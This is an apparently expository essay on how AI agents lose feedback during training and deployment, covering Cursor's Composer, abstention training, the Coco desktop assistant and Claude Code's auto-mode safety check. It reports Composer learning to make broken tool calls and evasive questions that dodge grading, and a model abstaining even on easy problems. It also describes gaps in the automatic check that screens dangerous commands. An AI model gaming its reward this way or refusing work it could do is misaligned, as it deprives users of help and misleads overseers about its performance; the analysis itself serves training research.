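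In the earlier cases, missing feedback was a by-product. A lender refuses an applicant to avoid a default, and so loses the repayment record. Even Cursor Tab's zero reward for silence was meant to spare programmers bad suggestions. A broken tool call from Composer helped nobody, and its only advantage was that it kept a likely failure out of the training data, so training rewarded the absence of feedback itself. Outcomes were more likely to be missing when Composer was less likely to succeed, and further training strengthened that link.

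### What each treatment encourages

Cursor hasn't published the rewards involved, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

on average. With a 20% chance of success, that is −0.6, so a broken call that training ignores is the better choice. If the trainer scores the broken call at −1, the attempt is better by 0.4.

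Training can favour a broken call without rewarding it. When attempts fail, training makes further attempts less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, the alternatives, including broken calls, become more likely. On a task with an 80% chance of success, attempts receive an average reward of 0.6, so they become more common. This would explain why Composer's broken calls appeared on tasks it was likely to fail.

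If asking a question always scores 0, asking is better than any attempt with less than a 50% chance of success. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for a language model that can answer "I don't know". Harsher penalties for failure raise the threshold, as they do for Tab's suggestions.

Dropping an example and scoring it zero can have different effects, although they look equivalent in this simple calculation. Many training methods run the same task several times and compare each result with the group's average. Suppose ten tries produce one success, four failures and five broken calls. The last three columns show how far each result is above or below the average.

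| Treatment of broken calls | Group average | Success | Failure | Broken call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | −0.6 | +1.6 | −0.4 | no effect |
| Score them 0 | −0.3 | +1.3 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| Score them −1 | −0.8 | +1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

A score of zero makes the broken calls more likely because it is above the average. Dropping them doesn't discourage them, and only the score of −1 makes them less likely.

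This comparison is difficult with live users, who normally get one reply to each request. A trainer might instead compare each attempt with the average for all scored attempts, but dropping examples could then lead the agent to avoid grading on more and more kinds of task. Suppose three equally common kinds of task have success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, so attempts earn −0.6, 0 and 0.6 on average. The overall average is 0, and training moves the agent towards broken calls on the hardest kind. Once those tasks disappear from the data, the overall average rises to 0.3. The middle kind is now below average, so the agent starts to make broken calls there too. Jackson and colleagues don't say which comparison Cursor used.

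Scoring every missing outcome as a failure removes this escape but encourages reckless attempts. An attempt with a 1% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.98, slightly higher than the −1 for honestly stopping. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova et al., 2025) describes this problem in coding agents whose main reward was 1 if their code passed the tests and 0 otherwise. The reward encouraged the agents to submit something "at any cost", even when it was unlikely to work.

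A failing score makes sense for a malformed call, since an agent never has a good reason to produce one. It makes less sense for a failure the agent didn't cause, such as the training server failing to build a project, because it penalises whatever the agent happened to do. *LEGO-RL* (2026) therefore recommends reporting a failed set-up explicitly instead of recording it as zero reward.

### Similar effects in other training

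Golubev and colleagues describe a problem closely parallel to the broken calls. Developers often discard runs that exceed a model's maximum length, but in the team's experience, the agent in these runs was often stuck in a loop. Discarding them removed the examples that would have taught the agent not to loop, so looping could become more frequent during training.

*UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in a model that solves mathematical problems. When the researchers discarded answers that reached the length limit, answers quickly grew longer. They switched to scoring answers that reached the limit 0, the same as wrong answers, while correct answers scored 1.

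*DAPO* (2025) makes a reasonable case for discarding over-long answers, arguing that penalising them adds noise to the reward because a model may be reasoning well when it runs out of space. The evidence is mixed. *Part I* (2025) compared training techniques and found that discarding over-long answers made responses longer under a 20,000-token limit but shorter under an 8,000-token limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that penalties added a lot of noise under short limits but worked better than discarding in the final stage, when the limit was about 32,000 tokens. Discarding seems most harmful when most of the discarded runs are bad, as Composer's broken calls were. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the company saw no benefit from discarding over-long runs in small experiments and decided to keep them.

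Some developers still exclude malformed runs. *VeriGraph* (2026) trains a data analysis agent and ignores any run without a successful tool call, so that the agent won't imitate its own mistakes early in training. This is a good reason for a model that learns by copying examples. But when a model learns from rewards, a below-average score already makes a bad run less likely, and excluding the run removes that correction.

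Penalties seem to keep invalid actions rare. In *PGPO* (2026), agents trained with such a penalty in a simulated online shop took invalid actions in 1.69% of cases over all of training, but only 0.13% in the last 30 steps. There was no comparison without the penalty, so other parts of the training may explain some of the improvement.

An agent with a safe option can learn to take it even on problems it could reliably solve. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, giving it 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. The model initially got 70.1% of its answers right, so answering and abstaining would earn the same average score at a penalty of 0.701 / 0.299, or about 2.34. After training with a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. After training with four times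 that penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training.

Abstaining on those easy problems was a mistake even under the harsh penalty. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) suggests that training the model to abstain on hard questions also makes it abstain on easy ones, because it uses some of the same internal machinery to decide whether to answer each question. In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, the model stopped answering within 80 training steps. After that, the training data no longer contained answers that could show some problems were worth attempting, much as the calendar assistant's estimate stopped changing once the assistant declined everything.

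When the penalty was only 25% above break-even, the model still answered 94% of problems, because practice raised its accuracy enough to make answering worthwhile.

### Useful questions and evasive ones

Cursor couldn't have solved its second problem simply by penalising every question. Suppose Composer has a 20% chance of success on two requests. One describes a difficult bug clearly, so a question wouldn't help. The other is easy but vague, and the user's answer would raise the chance of success to 90%. If every question gets the same score, the agent will ask about both requests when that score is above −0.6 and attempt both without asking when it is lower.

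The trainer can separate the questions by giving each one credit for what happens next. Suppose an interruption lowers the reward by 0.2. Asking about the vague request is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is better than guessing, worth −0.6. Asking about the bug is worth −0.6 − 0.2 = −0.8, so the agent does better by attempting a fix immediately.

Researchers have tried several ways to reward only useful questions:

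- *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives 0.3 for a question about information the agent really lacks and −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one.
- *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives −0.8 for a question that misses every known gap, but −2 for answering too early.
- *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question according to how much more likely it makes the correct final answer.
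- *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) sets a budget for the expected cost of questions in each session, so developers don't have to find the right penalty for each one.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) applies the same idea to refusals by penalising a model only when it refuses a question that has an answer. Without this penalty, the model's accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply.

Most of these methods require the trainer to know in advance what information is missing or what the correct answer is. Researchers who write their own tasks know this, but Cursor usually doesn't know what a live user had in mind. Cursor could judge the agent's question by the edit that follows, but there is no edit if the user gives up after a pointless question.

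### What the average reward hides

Average reward is a poor way to detect this kind of problem because it can rise as the agent gets less useful. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks, half with a 20% chance of success and half with an 80% chance. It attempts them all at first, then learns to avoid 90% of the hard ones by making broken calls or asking questions.

| | Attempts every task | Avoids most hard tasks |
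|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 500 | 410 |
| Share of tasks attempted | 100% | 55% |
| Average reward if avoided tasks are dropped | 0 | 0.49 |
| Average reward if avoided tasks score 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Average reward if avoided tasks score −1 | 0 | −0.18 |

The agent solves 90 fewer tasks, but its average reward rises unless avoided tasks count as failures. The change shows up in the share of tasks it attempts, whatever the scoring rule. Jackson and colleagues don't report Composer's average reward while its editing rate was falling, but the average of a reward that favoured questions over risky edits would have shown little sign of the decline.

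Cursor argues that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with than a simulation does, and that each attempt becomes a "bug report" for improving the training. The argument is more convincing for the questions, which users could see and Cursor could count, than for the broken calls, because users' annoyance couldn't affect the reward as long as Cursor discarded those examples.

Developers therefore need to count actions before they filter the data. *My FAULT* (2026) tracks an agent's invalid actions as a share of all recorded steps. If a developer removes the invalid steps first, the measured rate is always zero.

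An average can also hide changes when it includes every outcome. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that initially hit the length limit on about 40% of its answers, which were scored as wrong. Overall accuracy rose during training, although accuracy among finished answers fell sharply over the first 100 steps. This was possible because more answers finished in time.

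Action rates can also be misleading. A falling editing rate might only mean that users are asking for more explanations and fewer changes, and a stable rate can hide poor choices about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) found that agents with similar rates of asking about vague instructions could differ substantially in how well they judged whether a question was needed.

Cursor now also tests these choices directly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes one set of tests with ambiguous requests and another with questions that the agent should answer without editing code. While monitoring training, Cursor found other unwanted habits, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, and added rewards to correct them when necessary.

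Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. Users currently react to an edit within about an hour, but an agent working in the background may return to them only every few hours. Cursor could still count the agent's edits, questions and broken calls while it works.

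## Desktop assistants that infer missed needs from later behaviour

Cursor could see when Composer failed to deliver what users had asked for. An assistant that watches a person work and decides when to offer help has no request to be judged against. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant of this kind, Coco, and a method for finding the moments when it should have offered help. The team came mainly from NVIDIA, Stanford and MIT.

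Coco's Observer Agent is a language model that can read images and runs on the user's computer. At short intervals, it receives recent screenshots, the user's clicks and keystrokes, and its earlier notes. It records what the user is doing and why, then decides whether offering help is worth the interruption. If so, a small pop-up describes the help in a few words, with a button marked "Help me with this". The user sees the full suggestion only after clicking.

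Coco counts a click as a success and a dismissal as a mistake. It also counts a pop-up that disappears unclicked as a mistake, although the user may have been on the phone.

An agent gets these reactions only when it offers help. Shao and colleagues warn that an agent trained on them alone could fall into a "degenerate policy", in which it offers help less often and so receives fewer signals. The calendar assistant similarly stopped learning once it declined every invitation.

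### Marking a silence as a mistake

To find the needs it missed, Coco rereads its notes while the computer is idle. Suppose a user spends forty minutes copying figures from a dozen invoices into a spreadsheet, then pastes the last few into ChatGPT. Coco offered nothing throughout. The same model that made those decisions now works through four steps:

1. It searches the whole record for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating an operation, getting stuck or turning to an AI tool. It must cite at least three observations, and the need must concern a whole piece of work, such as entering invoices, rather than a single typo or failed command.
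2. It looks for the earliest silent moment at which Coco could already have recognised the need and help would have justified an interruption, perhaps the third invoice. It drops the case if its confidence is below 75% or if the user already had equivalent help.
3. It marks that silence as a mistake and rewrites Coco's notes on the moment to bring out the need, using only what was on record at the time.
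4. It adds the corrected example to the accepted and rejected offers. Coco then updates itself, either by adjusting a small set of the model's weights or by revising a list of up to 50 rules about the user.

Coco imputes the missing feedback, as lenders do in reject inference, but from better evidence. A lender uses other people's loans to guess whether a refused applicant would have repaid, whereas Coco uses what the same user did next.

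Users can also correct some of the wrong guesses. If the scan marks too many silences as mistakes, Coco makes unwanted offers that the user dismisses, but if the scan overlooks a need, Coco continues to stay silent. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the scan finds possible opportunities rather than confirmed wishes. In effect, it selects where Coco explores, and they rely on users' later reactions to show which offers are wanted.

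### How well Coco did

Researchers often score proactive assistants with F1, which combines two rates. *Precision* is the share of offers that the user wanted. *Recall* is the share of moments when the user wanted help at which the assistant offered it. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an assistant makes 20 offers, the user wants 12 of them, and the assistant misses 12 other moments when the user wanted help. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 0.55. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of several users, so each user counts equally.

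Shao and colleagues built a benchmark from recordings of 108 long computer tasks. A language model, Kimi-K2.6, played four personas with different attitudes towards being helped and decided at each moment whether each persona would want help. The researchers kept a label only if two further runs agreed with it. People then checked the "yes" labels but not the "no" labels, so where Kimi overlooked a need, the benchmark still treats offering no help as correct.

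Before adapting to a persona, three small models scored a macro F1 between 0.12 and 0.19. They rarely offered help, with recall between 8% and 19%. After adapting, they scored between 0.35 and 0.48. The table shows the model with the highest final score. The last column, calculated from the benchmark's label counts, gives the F1 of an assistant that offers help at every moment.

| Persona | Moments when help is wanted | F1 before | F1 after | F1 if always offering |
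|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over repetitive work | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Delegates whole sub-tasks | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Prefers to learn | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Wants occasional drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average | 35% | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

The rise in F1 mostly shows that a nearly silent model learned to offer help, and nearly all of it came from the two personas who often want help. Constant offers would score 0.44 on average, more than the other two models scored after adapting (0.43 and 0.35), because F1 gives no credit for staying silent at the right time. Coco did learn something useful, since when correct silences are counted, the adapted model was right 78% of the time and constant offers would be right 35% of the time.

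The benchmark doesn't test the scan, because it labels every moment, including the silent ones, and so gives the models the complete feedback that a real assistant lacks.

In a second test, ten people used Coco on their own computers for a week, and its macro F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. An offer counted as correct if the participant gave it a thumbs-up, and as a false alarm if they gave it a thumbs-down or didn't open the pop-up. A need counted as missed only if the participant asked Coco for help while it was silent.

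Shao and colleagues note that counting participants' requests may underestimate the number of missed needs. Suppose a participant approves 10 offers, rejects 10 and makes 5 requests, which gives an F1 of 0.57. If the participant had 20 other needs and didn't mention them, the true F1 is 0.36. The measured score would also rise if participants gave up asking or took their questions to ChatGPT instead.

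Six of the ten participants received no helpful suggestions on the first day, and all six later received some. This result doesn't depend on the count of missed needs. But the study had no comparison group and no version of Coco without the scan. Coco also learned from accepted offers, rejections and direct requests during the week, so the scan's contribution is unknown.

### When a struggle is not a wish for help

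The scan assumes that someone who struggles would have welcomed an offer of help. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) tested a game's support agent with ten players, four of whom complained about help they hadn't requested. They rarely objected to its content, and several valued the same explanations when they sought them out. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) suggests one reason, which is that anticipatory help can threaten people's sense of competence or independence. Yet in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), a participant who had to press a button for help thought the AI should step in when they were struggling.

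Suppose two users each get stuck 100 times. One would welcome help 80 times and the other, who likes to work things out alone, only 20. If the scan marks every silence as a mistake, it is wrong 20 times for the first user and 80 times for the second. Dismissals can correct this, but only after Coco has interrupted the second user repeatedly. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* that badly timed help leads people to ignore suggestions or turn the feature off. Once a user turns it off, there are no more dismissals to correct the scan.

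Even a later request for help doesn't prove that the user wanted it earlier. The user who pasted the last invoices into ChatGPT wanted help at that point, but the scan counts this as evidence that they already wanted it at the third invoice, when they may have preferred to carry on alone.

The scan can't find needs that leave no trace. If someone misses an important clause in a contract, reads on and signs, nothing on the screen shows that they needed help. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) found that people are often reluctant to ask for help even when they know they need it. People who don't realise that AI could do a task won't ask either, and they are the users Shao and colleagues most hope to reach. The scan also misses one-off needs because it requires three observations.

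The scan also can't recover a struggle that the observer didn't record, because it uses the observer's notes rather than the original screenshots.

A developer could measure these errors by asking users whether they had needed help when the assistant stayed silent. Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, with 32 people answering general-knowledge questions. Their system used skin and mouse sensors to predict when a person needed an explanation. After every question, it asked whether the person had needed help, even if it had offered none. Help at the predicted moments raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 62%. In earlier surveys where people had to request clarifications, often fewer than 10% did so.

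Coco can't ask users about every moment, but it could ask about a random sample. Suppose it was silent 1,000 times and the scan marked 50 of those silences as mistakes. Users confirm 30 of the 50, and say they wanted help in 8% of a random sample of the other 950. That implies about 76 more missed needs, so the scan found 30 of 106, or 28%. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people are poor at predicting when they will want help, so questions about a particular recent moment should be more reliable than general settings chosen in advance. The paper recommends learning from which suggestions people accept, but that would give Coco no feedback on the times it stayed silent.

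### When the agent has already done the task

The scan works because the user carried on alone when Coco stayed silent, so the record shows what they did without help. When an agent does the work pre-emptively, the record shows only what the user did afterwards.

If the assistant had filled in the spreadsheet itself as soon as it saw the second invoice, the user wouldn't have copied the other figures, got stuck or opened ChatGPT. The record would look the same whether the user was pleased, had wanted to check each figure while typing it, or had meant to leave out half the invoices. A scan could look for users who delete or redo the assistant's work, but it would find only the mistakes that people notice and bother to fix.

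Coco mostly avoids this problem by waiting for the user to click before it helps. But as it offers help more often and users accept it, the scan has less unassisted work to examine.

### Simulated users who rate silence

A simulated user can react to actions that were never taken. In *ProPerSim*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a virtual home where language models played 32 personas going about their day. Every two and a half minutes, an assistant proposed two options, which could include making no recommendation. The simulated user rated both on content, frequency, timing and manner, and each night the researchers trained the assistant to prefer the higher-rated option.

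This supplies both kinds of missing feedback within the simulation, because the assistant receives ratings for staying silent and for the option it didn't take. Over 14 simulated days, the average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3 out of 4. The assistant cut its recommendations from about 24 an hour to 6 while still receiving ratings that could help it learn when to speak.

Three graduate students judged 90.54% of the simulated ratings reasonable, but a reasonable rating may differ from the one a real person would give. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulators were too cooperative, rarely pushed back after an error and gave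 more positive feedback than people did. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

If simulated users of proactive assistants are also too agreeable, training on them would make an assistant interrupt too much. The error may differ between groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

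Simulation is easier to defend as a starting point. Xuan and colleagues trained an assistant on interactions with 1,000 simulated personas, then adapted it to each real user through simple feedback. In a study with 30 people, participants reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant adapted. This approach might have helped the six Coco users who received nothing useful on the first day, though real users' reactions would still be needed to correct errors learned from the personas.

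### Replaying a moment with every possible action

If the missing outcome concerns the task itself, a developer can sometimes go back and try the alternatives. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agents' Last Doubt*, using a simulated environment for agents that use software tools. At each decision point, they copied the environment's state and made the agent take a different kind of action in each copy: ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task in each copy as usual, and the researchers scored the result for success, cost and unauthorised irreversible actions.

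They collected 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 decision points. Because they tried every permitted action, they needed no propensity weighting. The method could also handle pre-emption, since the agent can act in one copy and wait in another, making both outcomes observable.

The labels were noisy, however. The researchers ran each action only once, and when they repeated the labelling, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. Each label also describes a single intervention, after which the original agent takes over. When a controller trained on these labels intervened throughout a task, the agent's score fell by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the controller handed control back after choosing the same action three times in a row, the score rose by 0.034, but unauthorised irreversible actions still became more common.

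Replay has a more basic limit for an assistant like Coco, because a developer can copy a desktop's files and open windows but not the person using it. Running an action on the copy can show whether it would have completed the spreadsheet, but the reaction to being interrupted would have to come from a simulated user.

### Reviewers who spot a missing instruction

Human reviewers can also supply some of the missing evidence. Many coding agents load a file of standing instructions, often called AGENTS.md, at the start of each session. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) examines what reviewers can learn from transcripts of those sessions. Reviewers can see whether the agent followed an instruction in the file and whether that instruction did harm, but they notice a missing instruction only if its absence causes a visible failure.

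The number of such sightings doesn't measure how valuable the instruction would be. If the instruction matters in 10% of sessions and reviewers notice half of those, they report it in 5%. They would also report it in 5% if it mattered in half of all sessions and they noticed a tenth of those. These rates also don't measure how serious each failure was.

The paper also works out how many sightings a curator should require before adding an instruction. Suppose reviewers mistakenly suggest each of 100 useless instructions about once in 1,000 sessions, and notice one real gap about once in ten sessions. Over 500 sessions, requiring only one sighting would add about 39 useless instructions. Requiring a second sighting within 50 sessions would add only about 2, but would delay the useful instruction by about ten sessions. Requiring a third would exclude those 2 but add another ten sessions of delay.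 Two sightings are therefore best if a ten-session delay does more harm than 2 useless instructions but less than 37.

This calculation assumes that sightings are independent. Coco's three observations may all come from the same afternoon with the same invoices, in which case they provide little more evidence than one would. However, Coco is prompted to prefer evidence spread over time.

If curators delete the instructions that agents ignore most, they can remove a helpful instruction that agents often overlook and keep a harmful one that they follow consistently. The paper proves that this rule takes no account of an instruction's value.

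### What benchmarks count as need

Researchers who compare proactive assistants have to decide what counts as needing help, and their definitions vary widely. In a table of 13 benchmarks and studies, Tang and colleagues list several:

- ProAgentBench uses a month of computer logs and treats the moment a person opened a language model as the moment of need. It therefore misses everyone who needed help and didn't ask a model for it.
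- ProactiveBench scores an assistant partly with a model that predicts whether users would accept its help.
- PROBE puts a problem in every one of its 1,000 invented scenarios, so it tests what help to give but never whether to stay silent.

An assistant can do well on such tests and still make its users worse off. Tang and colleagues cite research in which a system predicted failures accurately, but its interventions lowered the success rate because they sometimes disrupted work that would have succeeded.

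Eleven of the 13 entries measured no outcomes for people. Of the other two, ProMemAssist observed 12 people for about an hour, and SCALA followed 1,508 students for a semester, but by design it didn't link individual students to their questions and had no comparison group. Tang and colleagues conclude that none of the 13 can identify the long-term benefit of intervening.

During a week with Coco, one participant took up its suggestion of quiz questions while studying and kept using them, and Coco became better at timing them. Her acceptances show that she liked the quizzes, but not whether she learned more than she would have without them. To measure such effects, Tang and colleagues suggest trials that randomize, at real decision points, whether the assistant intervenes, and that track the outcomes users care about over a longer period.

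## Permission prompts replaced by an automatic check

How much the loss of feedback matters depends on how much thought people put into giving it. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on this for its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask users before most actions that edited files, ran commands or reached the network. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on several plans would start in *auto mode* (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In this mode, a second language model checks actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. By late November, Anthropic had extended this default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with few exceptions. Users can still switch back to manual approval.

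Each prompt that disappears takes an approval or a refusal with it, so auto mode is a form of pre-emption.

Anthropic doesn't describe using these answers to learn users' preferences. Under its *Data usage* policy, it may train models on sessions from personal accounts if the user allows it, but by default it doesn't train on commercial customers' code or prompts. Claude Code also keeps notes on corrections and on approaches the user confirms, but Anthropic doesn't say these notes include answers to permission prompts. The question here is therefore what an agent could learn from a record of these answers if it did use one.

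### How little an approval reveals

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

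Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the automatic check blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Combining these totals with the number of commands that only one side caught gives the full comparison:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Keeping the testers' answers alongside the check would have stopped only six more dangerous commands, 943 instead of 937. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe, but he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

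The testers' answers also got worse with repetition. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a likely cause, but people who click quickly may also reach the fiftieth prompt more often, which could explain part of the drop.

These figures give a rough idea of how much an approval reveals about a command. An approval multiplies the odds that the command is safe by the approval rate for safe commands divided by the approval rate for dangerous ones. If nearly all real prompts concern safe commands, the first rate is about 97%. The testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 86.4%, so the factor is

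0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.12.

The first rate in this calculation comes from ordinary users and the second from paid testers, who weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than users who could lose their own files. But even if ordinary users refused half of all dangerous commands, the factor would only be 1.94.

If one command in 100 is dangerous, an approval with a factor of 1.12 lowers the chance of danger from 1% to about 0.9%. After 50 prompts the factor is about 1.02, and an approval barely changes that chance. Learning from these answers wouldn't improve an agent's decisions, just as watching the person didn't help the robot in the two-option game when the person was less accurate than the robot's own guess.

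Many users had already stopped answering permission prompts before auto mode became the default. As of June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and 62% had turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. That click is feedback, but it also prevents later feedback. If the user changes their mind about a command the following week, the record still contains only the original approval.

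### Why a rejected plan reveals more

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it changes any files, and users reject 39% of these plans. An answer that is almost always yes can't carry much information. At a 97% approval rate, each answer can carry at most 0.19 bits, compared with 0.96 bits at 61%. These are upper limits, since someone who answered by tossing a coin would provide no information about what they wanted.

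When users reject a plan, the rejection probably reflects their preferences, because plans concern decisions they usually make themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of execution decisions, such as which command to run. A user who wants a new login page may have a firm opinion about whether it should support passwords, but none about which command installs a package.

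A rejected plan also leads to an explanation. A user who chooses to keep planning can tell Claude Code what to change or edit the plan directly. Suppose Claude proposes storing customer records in a new database and the user replies that the company must keep them in the existing one. That reply rules out many later mistakes, whereas a refused command may not show whether the user objected to the command, its timing or the whole approach.

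Users may ask for a plan mainly when a task is difficult or they are unsure what they want, and one task can produce several rejected drafts, so the 39% doesn't measure how often Claude misunderstands people in general.

Auto mode keeps this form of feedback, but it encourages Claude to work without stopping for clarifying questions unless the user's request relies on them. Losing those questions could be worse than losing the permission prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), 35% of the times Claude stopped itself were to offer a choice between approaches, and another 13% were to clarify a vague request. Claude learns from the answers which option the user prefers.

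### What an interruption reveals

The same study found that experienced users manually approve fewer actions and interrupt more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. New users interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between receiving a message and stopping), and experienced users interrupted about 9%.

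Anthropic suggests that experienced users have stopped checking each step in advance and watch for problems instead. It acknowledges that they may take on harder tasks, and that the default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. People who were unhappy with Claude Code may also have left before becoming experienced, so the figures don't show that any particular person changed their habits.

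An interruption takes more effort than answering a prompt, because the user has to notice something and decide to step in. Its timing also helps show which part of the work prompted the reaction. But it isn't always a complaint. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, and the most common were:

- supplying missing technical context or a correction (32%)
- Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%)
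- having enough help to continue alone (7%)
- wanting to take the next step personally, such as testing the code (7%)

An agent that treated every interruption as a rejection of its last action would misread many of them. Someone who stops Claude so they can run the tests themselves may be happy with the code. The agent can learn from the interruption which part of the job that person wants to keep, but it couldn't learn this from a series of approvals.

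A lack of interruptions is as hard to interpret as a lack of undos, because the user may not have been watching. Users may watch less often in auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. A lack of interruptions during those hours would not show whether he agreed with each step.

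### Planting a question with a known answer

Besides allowing a comparison with the automatic check, the dangerous command planted in the tester study lets developers measure the quality of the feedback as well as its quantity. They ordinarily can't tell whether an approval was thoughtful because nobody knows what the right answer was, but the right answer to a planted command is known.

One planted item per person measures only the group's average. A catch rate of 13.6% could mean that everyone notices about one dangerous command in seven. But the rate would be almost the same if 10% of people caught 90% of such commands and the other 90% caught only 5%:

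0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5%.

A second planted item would separate these possibilities. About 14% of those who caught the first item would catch the second if everyone were equally attentive, compared with about 62% if the group consisted of a careful minority and a careless majority. In the latter case, an agent that learns from approvals should give much more weight to the careful users' answers. Assuming both kinds of user approve 97% of safe commands, an approval from a careful user would multiply the odds that a command is safe by 9.7, and one from a careless user by only 1.02.

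Users' judgment of danger is easier to test than their taste, because people broadly agree on which commands are dangerous. To test taste, a developer could use preferences the user has already stated. Suppose a user has told Claude to always install packages with the tool pnpm, never npm. The developer could occasionally ask the user to approve an npm command that won't run whatever the answer. If the user approves it, either their preference has changed or they aren't reading the prompts, and a follow-up question could settle which.

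Each planted item wastes a moment of the user's time, and users who discover that some prompts are fake may trust the real ones less. If people read more carefully because they know about the tests, the results won't apply once the tests stop. Someone who notices an obviously destructive command may still miss a subtle one.

### Refusals on grounds of taste

A refusal reveals more than an approval, and the automatic check can't replace it. The check tests whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, but not whether that user would like the result.

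Most refusals probably had little to do with danger. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, 10 of them for dangerous commands, users would refuse 30 at the overall rate of 3%. If they were as attentive as the testers, only one or two of those refusals would be of dangerous commands. The other 28 or so would be of harmless commands that users disliked, wanted to run themselves or refused by accident. Auto mode removes nearly all of these refusals. In tests described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, and there is no reason to think users would have refused those same actions.

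Auto mode lets Claude edit most files in the working directory without review, so many matters of taste never reach the check. When users approved each edit by hand, they could refuse one because the code was clumsy or a name was bad. Now they can compare versions afterwards and fix what they dislike, but the record contains only the objections they bother to act on.

Users can still state their preferences in advance. If someone writes "don't push", the check blocks Claude from uploading code to the shared repository, even though the check's default rules would allow it. That limit lasts until the user lifts it, unless Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message. Users can also write a rule that restores the prompt for chosen commands. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails because he dislikes Claude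 dealing with other people on his behalf. Such rules help users who know what they want, but a prompt could also reveal a preference they hadn't thought to mention.

The check sometimes misjudges what users want. In a test, the earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it could take a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 cases came from actions that Anthropic employees had refused, so removing prompts also removes a source of test cases.

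Most of the remaining permission feedback concerns blocked actions, which Anthropic lists so that users can let Claude retry them. With the error rates above, the check would block about 13 of 1,000 commands, including 4 harmless ones, and let one dangerous command through. Users' reactions to the blocked commands can show that the check was too strict about the 4 harmless ones, but not that it missed a dangerous one. A developer who adjusted the check using only these reactions would tend to loosen it. Users may still notice a missed command that deletes important files, but they probably won't notice one that was merely unwanted.

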